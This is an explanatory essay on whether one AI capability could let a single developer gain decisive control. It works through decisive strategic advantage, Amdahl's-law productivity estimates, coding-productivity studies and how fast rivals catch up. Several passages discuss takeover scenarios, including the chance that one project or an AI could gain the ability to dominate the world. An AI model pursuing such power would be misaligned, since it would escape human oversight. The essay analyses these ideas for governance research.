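# When one capability could give a single AI developer decisive control

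## What it means for one capability to shift control

A handful of companies, called *frontier developers*, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. A model may be far stronger at one kind of work, such as finding security flaws in software or doing the research behind the next model, than at others. When only one developer has a model with such a strength, it gets more done with the same people and computers. AI governance and safety researchers have long disagreed about where this leads. Some think the developer could get far enough ahead of everyone else to gain power over markets or governments. Others expect the advantage to fade before it matters much.

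The question is whether a capability that multiplies one actor's effectiveness can put that actor in control. A *capability multiplier* is the factor by which one AI capability raises an actor's output in one kind of work. If a team used to find one security flaw a week and now finds ten, the multiplier is 10. Control is harder to define. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The advantage an actor needs therefore depends on who is resisting, since a competitor resists very differently from an army or a board of directors.

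### Control of a market, a state, or the company itself

In a market, the resistance comes from competitors and from customers who can buy elsewhere. Companies fairly often overcome it with a product that stays better or cheaper for long enough. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Neither company governs a country, and both are small next to the world economy. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that no company earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter.

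Market control matters more if the losers can never win it back. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines its title term as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance on any timescale that matters. It contrasts this with a first-mover advantage, a head start that runs out. The leader and follower in the report are whole economies, though, and the idea needs some care when the leader is a company, because a government can fine, split or nationalise a company on its own territory, which nobody can do to a bloc of countries.

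A state can resist with soldiers, police, courts and voters, so defeating one from outside takes an enormous advantage. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, but he does not think a company could. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reports this view in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) and replies that the company would not have to fight. He imagines the company taking over the American government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery". 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have several times seized a country with no technological advantage, by persuading the other forces not to intervene. Taking over a state from inside may therefore require a much smaller advantage than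 defeating it from outside. But the same overview says that whoever seized one government would still be a long way from deciding everything that happens in the world.

Someone can gain control over the company itself without any lead over rivals, because the people who might resist are colleagues. Company leaders have always depended on boards and senior executives who could refuse to go along, and Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's wishes without them. The situation to watch for is *exclusive access*, in which only a few people can use a powerful AI capability. A chief executive with exclusive access at the fifth-best developer has a great deal of power over that company but little beyond it. At the leading developer, the same access could affect everyone, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), write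 that almost all global power could end up with "a single country, a single company, or even just one person".

### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for the power to control the whole world is *decisive strategic advantage*, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the definition that Sytsma gives alongside his own, an actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor can be a state or a company, and in Bostrom's discussion it can also be an AI.

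The definition concerns an ability, so an actor might have the advantage and never use it, out of caution or scruple, or might try to use it and fail through bad luck, as Kokotajlo notes in his review. The advantage also depends on everyone else's position. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from attack, now and later.

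Later writers have both broadened and narrowed the term. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and adds that this position must last indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses a narrower term, decisive military advantage. How much capability any of these would take is an open question, so any threshold stated with confidence is a guess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would need as problems for future research.

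A developer with a decisive lead could form a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a tyranny, but a democratic world republic would also qualify. Technology offers one route to a singleton, since an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. An actor could also gain that lead and not go on to form a singleton.

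An immensely capable AI does not necessarily give anyone a decisive advantage. Katja Grace (2014) explains why in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to Bostrom's fifth chapter. Copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity, but different parties around the world might control different copies. She adds that control of new technologies is usually divided in this way.

### A broad advantage or a single overwhelming one

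Most writing on decisive strategic advantage describes an actor that is better at nearly everything. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2021 review distinguished a "broad" advantage, which is systematic across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is an overwhelming advantage in a single, highly important capability.

The commenter argues that the easy discoveries in any field come first, so a capability improves quickly when a developer begins to pursue it in earnest, then levels off. Developers start in different places and pursue different capabilities, which compete for the same staff and money. One developer should therefore end up far ahead in one capability and another developer in a different one, which would make large leads in a single capability fairly common. The commenter also sees a limit to these leads, because although software turns ideas into capability with unusually few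 resources, a strategic threat eventually has to take effect outside software.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945 is the obvious historical test. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities and kept building. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace commented that even if the United States could have dominated the world, the small group who built the bomb could hardly have done so for themselves, which seems the most useful point for judging a company.

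A similar limit applies to an AI that is superb at hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) classes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure as a "subnuclear superweapon", because it could confer sweeping advantages but would leave the victim with its nuclear missiles. The paper reserves "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that also upends the nuclear balance. An advantage in one capability therefore gives its owner control only over what that capability can affect, unless the owner can convert it into another kind of advantage.

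Some capabilities are easier to turn into control than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects a national project that seeks a decisive advantage to automate the development of AI first and then of other technologies, which would turn a large lead in one area into a lead in many. It also asks whether extraordinary skill at persuasion could provide a decisive advantage without a physical attack or an economic lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise leave open the possibility that some specific capability would suffice, but neither work demonstrates that one would.

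### One project races ahead, or everyone moves together

In an older argument about AI development, associated with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project builds an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody else has time to respond. The size of that project's lead over the second decides the outcome. According to Grace's account of Bostrom, leads in past technology races ranged from a few months to a few years. A lead that short can be enough if AI abilities rise steeply, because a project that starts slightly later may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in almost every field.

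Christiano, a guest in the same guide, took the opposing view that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the tool is good enough to outweigh the difference in size. The group usually sells or leases its technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. In wartime, when selling would arm the enemy, countries form coalitions and share within them until only a handful of factions remain. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

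Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output. The required factor shrinks as the team grows, so a developer that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a factor of only 100 to reach the same total. A commenter also objected that a project does not need to outproduce the world. It might be enough to dominate a small, well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere, or to keep stealing faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that a rich firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with robbing everyone. His reply is persuasive if the world sees the firm coming, but he conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against a completely unprepared world.

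*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a further reason to expect continuity. A slightly worse version of any powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and it will already have transformed the economy and the armed forces before the better version arrives. The leader would then face rivals almost as strong as itself. Christiano made a testable prediction, reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

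The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Kokotajlo (2019) took a middle position in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that even gradual progress could leave one project dominant, though he later withdrew a central step of the argument. The camps disagree about how abrupt the gains will be and how well a leader can keep them to itself, both of which are partly questions of measurement.

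### Developers A and B

In a hypothetical case, two frontier developers, A and B, have equal staff and equal numbers of chips. A gains a tool that does one kind of work 10 times faster. That work used to take up 40% of A's effort, and the other 60% continues at its old pace. B gets the same tool six months later.

A's capability multiplier is 10. Its *overall multiplier*, the factor by which its total output rises, is smaller because some of the work did not speed up. That slow 60% is a *bottleneck*, meaning work or a resource, such as chips, that does not speed up and so limits the total gain. People often quote the capability multiplier when they mean the overall one, and the difference can be very large.

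A's advantage over B also has two measures. The *clock-time lead* is how long B needs to reach A's current level. When the tool arrives, the lead in that kind of work is six months. If A does not improve the tool, the lead shrinks to three months after half that time. The *capability gap* is how much better A's systems are at a given moment. In that work, it stays at a factor of 10 until B catches up, so the gap can be huge even when the lead is short. Most of the difficulty comes from whatever A builds during the six months, which may remain after B catches up.

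*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to rivals. It can happen through publication, imitation, theft, staff who change employers, or independent discovery. It is fastest when someone releases an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If someone releases one in the second month that is as good as A's tool, B no longer has to wait until the seventh month.

Suppose A and B then compete for something only one of them can have. A *contest success function* is a formula that calculates each rival's chance of winning from their strengths. Its *decisiveness exponent* sets how strongly a small difference in strength affects that chance. A developer that is 10% stronger wins slightly more than half the time if the exponent is low, and almost always if it is very high.

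Whether A ends up in control, and of what, depends on the answers to six questions. The easier questions come first because a tiny gain in total output, or one that B matches within weeks, will often settle the matter.

1. How much does the tool raise A's total output, given the 60% of the work that did not speed up?
2. How long does A keep the tool to itself?
3. Does the lead feed on itself during that time, either because the tool speeds up AI research or because it brings in money that buys more chips?
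4. Is the resulting advantage large enough to decide the contest A is in, or does it only improve the odds?
5. Which governments, rivals or suppliers could stop A, and would they act in time?
6. Who inside A can use the tool, and who can refuse them?

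## How much one capability adds to a developer's total output

Suppose developer A used to need 100 days to make a certain improvement to its models, and 40 of those days went on work that its new tool does 10 times faster. Those 40 days shrink to 4, and the other 60 stay the same. A now needs 64 days, so its overall multiplier on output is 100/64, or only about 1.56.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is the speed-up, the time needed for a fixed amount of output falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/s. The output from a fixed amount of time is the inverse of that:

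overall multiplier = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Programmers call this formula Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

| Share of work sped up (p) | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
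| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column gives the maximum multiplier, 1/(1 − p). Even if the tool did its 40% of the work instantly, A would get only 1.67 times as much done. A therefore has little reason to make the tool faster. Doubling its speed from 10 to 20 raises the overall multiplier only from 1.56 to 1.61. Using it at its current speed on another 20% of the work raises the multiplier to 2.17.

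Near the bottom of the table, the result depends heavily on how much slow work remains. The ceiling is 10 if 10% remains and 100 if 1% remains, and a company would struggle to measure its own effort that precisely.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By the formula, a 100-fold gain is possible only if the work left to people was at most 1% of the original effort, and a 1,000-fold gain only if it was at most 0.1%. The same ceiling applies to the 100-fold gain that a developer with a hundred-billion-dollar budget would need to reach Christiano's ten trillion. A tool that excels at one kind of work can't produce gains this large unless that work was nearly everything the company did.

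### When the formula is too low or too high

The formula is exact if A needs its different kinds of work in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. Often, though, A can substitute one kind of work for another. For example, A might be able to check a new training method either by running a large experiment, which uses scarce chips, or by using an AI tool to predict the result. If the predictions are good, A can run fewer experiments, and the shortage of chips matters less. But if every new model needs a signature from the safety team, faster coding can't replace it.

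Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. It is zero for wheels and engines. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and those with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft note by an economist, gives a formula that includes it. With ε for the elasticity, it reads:

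overall multiplier = ((1 − p) + p × s^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

At an elasticity of exactly 1, this becomes s^p. With A's numbers, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | A's overall multiplier | Ceiling with an infinitely fast tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the bottleneck formula) | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.51 | none |
| 2 | 4.6 | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 10 | none |

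The bottleneck formula therefore gives the lower bound. The upper bound is the tool's full speed-up, which A reaches if it can drop the slow work and put everyone on the fast work. Most of the disagreement about how much AI speeds up a company is about which row of this table applies. Growth economists tend to favour the upper rows. Jones and Tonetti, who model automation in the American economy, set the elasticity below 1, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Cunningham cautions that a single elasticity may not hold when the savings are very large, because people may start to replace one thing with another only once the replacement is extremely cheap.

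Even the lower bound can be too high. It holds only if A can reassign the people whose time the tool has freed, and a programmer may not be able to do the work of a chip engineer or a lawyer. If nobody changes jobs and the work needs fixed proportions, A gains nothing, because the slow team can't keep up with the fast team's extra output. At an elasticity of 0.25, keeping everyone in their current jobs reduces A's multiplier from 1.70 to about 1.19. Over a six-month lead, how fast A can reorganise may matter as much as how fast the tool is.

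Chips or data, rather than people, may limit an AI developer's output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, chips for experiments, chips for running models, chips for training, and data as possible bottlenecks. Whether each one limits output depends on how well the others can replace it.

### Work that nobody did before

Both formulas start from how people spent their time before the tool arrived, so they mismeasure the gain when the tool makes new work possible. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody had been spending time on those fixes, so p was zero and the formula gives no gain. Counting the four years as output would make one engineer look implausibly productive. The value of the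 fixes lies between those extremes, but the time a person would have taken is a poor guide to where.

Cunningham compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and makes gold 99% cheaper. Measured by people's current spending, the machine is nearly worthless, because they spend almost nothing on gold. Once gold is cheap, they might use it more widely and spend 1% of their income on it. That much gold would have cost about their whole income at the old price, so measured by their new spending, the machine seems to double what they can afford. The true gain is much smaller, because most of the gold only replaces steel and bronze.

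METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates three quantities that people often confuse: the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the rise in the value of their work (METR, 2026). In its example, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program), which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. If the engineer values a balance of the two and reallocates the day sensibly, the speed-up is 67% on the old mix of tasks and 200% on the new mix, while value rises by 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quicker.

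People who report their own speed-up are probably thinking of their new mix of work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

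A more serious exception to the formula is a capability that lets a developer do something no number of extra staff could have done in the time available, such as breaking into a well-defended system before its owner repairs it. Such a capability should be judged by what the developer can do with it, rather than by how much it adds to total output.

### Evidence from software development

Software is the best place to test the bottleneck argument because programmers record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public data from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

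For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone for long periods, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the old level. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, the number of projects a developer worked on to 1.5 times, and releases (finished versions that users can install) to only 1.3 times. A multiplier based on lines of code would therefore be more than ten times as large as one based on releases.

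Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review or design, and passes on only part of the gain. The numbers fit an elasticity of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and the human effort, which makes the two strong complements. So a tool that helps modestly near the end of the chain can add more to final output than one that helps enormously at the beginning.

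The study also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the marketplaces. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data cannot show which. The study is also limited because it is observational, measures quality only indirectly, and leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves, which is the kind that matters most inside an AI developer.

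*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined that kind of software at one mid-sized company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

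Not all of that rise came from AI. He and his coauthors compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used developers whose AI use had not changed to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% to 18%, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising for months. It barely rose in code older than 2022. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers consider their result nearer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

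Review was the bottleneck because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which doubled the load on each reviewer. Managers responded by using AI to speed up review as well, which raised p in the formula. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed did not increase, which is encouraging, but that measure would miss slow damage such as code that nobody understands any more. A developer in a race could relieve its own bottleneck the same way, and might accept more risk to do it.

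Randomised trials would measure the size of the effect better, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI. *93% of developers use AI coding tools* (Dubach) reports METR's follow-up of February 2026, in which 57 developers did more than 800 tasks. Returning developers finished 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both margins of error include a slowdown. By then, 30% to 50% of the developers were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI, probably the ones on which it helped most. Some had also changed the kinds of task they attempted, so time saved in the experiment may not match value gained outside it (METR, 2026).

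### Reading a developer's own figures

Frontier developers know the most about their own productivity, and outsiders can rarely check what they publish. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports a test in which Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

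None of these numbers measures the speed-up of the whole company, though people often read them that way. The factor of 52 is especially easy to misread. It is how much faster the program ran after Claude rewrote it, not how much faster Claude works than a person. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading it as a real training speed-up, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The test does show rapid improvement on a fixed task.

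The 80% is a share of code, not p or an overall multiplier. With that share, total output could be unchanged, if Claude writes only what engineers would otherwise have written, or five times as large, if engineers write as much as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined more than 30 million GitHub commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by 3.6%.

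Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also says human review has become a new bottleneck, which it attributes to Amdahl's law. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even if researchers really became four times as productive, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because it also depends on chips. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic put its overall research gain "well short of" a doubling. One of METR's researchers guesses that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would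 take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, so around 40-fold. Redwood disputes this and thinks that researchers who really worked 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace.

In the bottleneck formula, the disagreement is about p, the share of what limits progress that comes from researchers' work. If progress doubles when that work becomes 3.5 times as fast, p is about 70%. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold speedup, p is about 51%. The forecasts become very different as the tools improve, because the first value caps the total speedup at about 3.3 times and the second at about 2.1. The value of p is also not fixed. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks that only people can do take up a growing part of the cost of research as everything else gets cheaper, and they eventually limit how fast research can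 go.

Data can reveal when a gain in one task has been mistaken for an equal gain in total output. The gain shrinks as the measure moves from activity towards finished products, as it did on GitHub. Work queues up for the people who have not sped up. Costs can also rise faster than output. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on one AI coding tool grew about twentyfold per developer in nine months, while pull requests grew 1.7 times.

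Time records can mislead in the other direction. Once A has its tool, the work the tool speeds up takes only 4 of every 64 days, or about 6% of A's effort. An analyst who used that 6% as p in the bottleneck formula would calculate an overall multiplier of 1.06 and dismiss the tool. The correct formula for shares measured after the speedup is (1 − q) + q × s, where q is the new share, and it gives 1.56.

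In the six months before B gets the tool, A does as much work as it would have done in about 9.4 months without it, which puts A about 3.4 months ahead. Someone who mistook the tool's factor of 10 for A's overall multiplier would expect 60 months of work, and would probably conclude that B had already lost.

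## How long rivals take to catch up

When B gets the tool after six months, it has to make up 3.4 months of work at the old pace. It now works 1.56 times as fast as before, so it needs about 2.2 months to reach the level A had on that day. In those 2.2 months A does another 3.4 months' worth of work, so B stays 2.2 months behind if nothing else changes.

So A can lose its monopoly on the tool and still keep the lead it gained from using it. That lead is smaller if the tool spreads sooner. If B had got an equally good tool after two months instead of six, it would be only about three weeks behind. A later invention that doubled both developers' speed would also cut the lead, to 1.1 months, although B would have as much work to make up as before.

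### Months, points and percentages

Outsiders can't see how much work a developer has done, so they compare released models' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. They can express a lag in months or in points, and the choice makes a big difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. That matched GPT-5.4, a closed model (one that outsiders can use but not download) from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

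GLM-5.2 had matched performance that was 3.4 months old. Nobody could know in June how long it would take to gain the other nine points. *How far behind are open models?* calls the first the backward-looking gap and the second the forward-looking gap. B's chances against A depend on the forward-looking gap, which an analyst can measure only after B has caught up.

Gaps between releases add more uncertainty. Each developer releases a model every few weeks or months, and a rival's new model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with the next-higher or next-lower-scoring model will get the lag wrong in one direction or the other. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and measure the lag between the lines.

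A model's percentage lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a poor measure of how far ahead it is, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the top model's percentage lead considerably without changing any model. This weakens the economist DeLong's argument, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business if the top model's lead on the index really has shrunk from 26% to 6%.

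### Kokotajlo's argument that a short lead could be enough

In 2019, Kokotajlo used military history to try to estimate how long a lead A would need to dominate. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He borrowed chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. His examples were mostly weapons. A single warship of a new type could sink a whole fleet of the old type, and fighter planes 30 years ahead of their opponents would be limited only by their ammunition.

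He then considered Christiano's forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. A lead of that length should therefore give the same dominance that a 30-year lead used to give, and technology companies quite often have leads that long.

The last step was to show that a project could keep its lead. Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak only slightly faster than they do now, because leaks depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company could fund it for years, as Google's parent did with DeepMind. He concluded that even a gradual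 transition had at least a 30% chance of giving one project, or one AI, the ability to take over the world.

The 30-year figure is the weakest part. It is a guess about large countries, and a company that starts out as a tiny fraction of the world economy would surely need more. His illustrative scenario also contains an arithmetic error. The lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

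### The mistake he found in 2021

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in clock time. He explained the difference with a toy model in which projects discover ideas and either hoard them or share them with everyone. In the model, the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones.

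If every project hoards everything, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate along a ramp onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the first car still reaches the highway only three seconds before the second.

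Suppose the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which helps the follower equally. The leader still pulls slightly further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time becomes much shorter because the follower can now gain the ideas it lacks much faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the 2019 argument. Suppose the field finds 100 ideas a year at first and A has 100 that nobody else has. By the 30-year rule, A needs 3,000 such ideas.

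| Situation | New ideas a year | A's private ideas | A's lead in time | Lead needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 100 | 100 | 1 year | 30 years |
| 10 times faster, mostly public ideas | 1,000 | 150 | 1.8 months | 3 years |
| 10 times faster, everything hoarded | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 30 times faster, everything hoarded | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 year | 1 year |

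The lead A needs shrinks in years, as Kokotajlo said, but it is always 3,000 ideas. Faster progress therefore brings A closer to dominance only if A finds the extra ideas itself and keeps them private. He concluded that holding a 3-year lead through the whole acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. When a commenter suggested tying dominance to the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo agreed that this would probably make a better model.

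The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. A known leader also attracts talent and investment, and it can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Leaks may still speed up less than research does, which would move the world towards the bottom rows of the table, as would a tool that let A's research accelerate itself. The quantity to estimate is therefore the share of important progress that happens inside A and stays there.

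### How long leads have lasted so far

GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for 100 days. Epoch counts 17 new leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top.

These figures make leads look shorter than they are, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. And the seven-week figure doesn't measure how long a rival needs to catch up, because a company one week behind and a company six months behind could both take first place with their next release.

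The lag of open-weight models is a better guide to how fast a capability reaches everyone. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, from January to May 2026. Its previous estimate, published in October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

The four-month figure comes from a generous test. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores at random and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag is six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about seven months.

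The lag is longer on tests whose questions are secret. Using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because their developers train on the public questions or very similar ones. The lag was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Some of the private results may exaggerate the lag. For example, OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, and testers often run open models on outside services that can make them perform slightly worse.

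More recent figures also exceed 4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (published in September 2026) and 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks (published in October). According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

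The lag varies over time, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a frontier developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, the first really capable open one appeared within four months. A capability that only A has is at the start of such a cycle, when leads are longest, so the average lag probably understates A's lead.

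### How a capability reaches rivals, and what could stop it

Most frontier developers already publish little about their best methods. Even if A stopped publishing its research altogether, rivals would still learn a great deal just from seeing that the capability is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because after one developer succeeds, others become willing to spend heavily on the same problem. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. To prevent this kind of imitation, A would have to conceal the capability itself as well as the method.

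A cannot prevent independent discovery. Rivals short of computing power have an incentive to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But Epoch expects richer developers to discover more, because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

Rivals can also train on A's output by sending its model a very large number of questions and teaching their own model to imitate the answers, which is often loosely called *distillation*. This takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a rival needs several-fold, but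 probably not tenfold.

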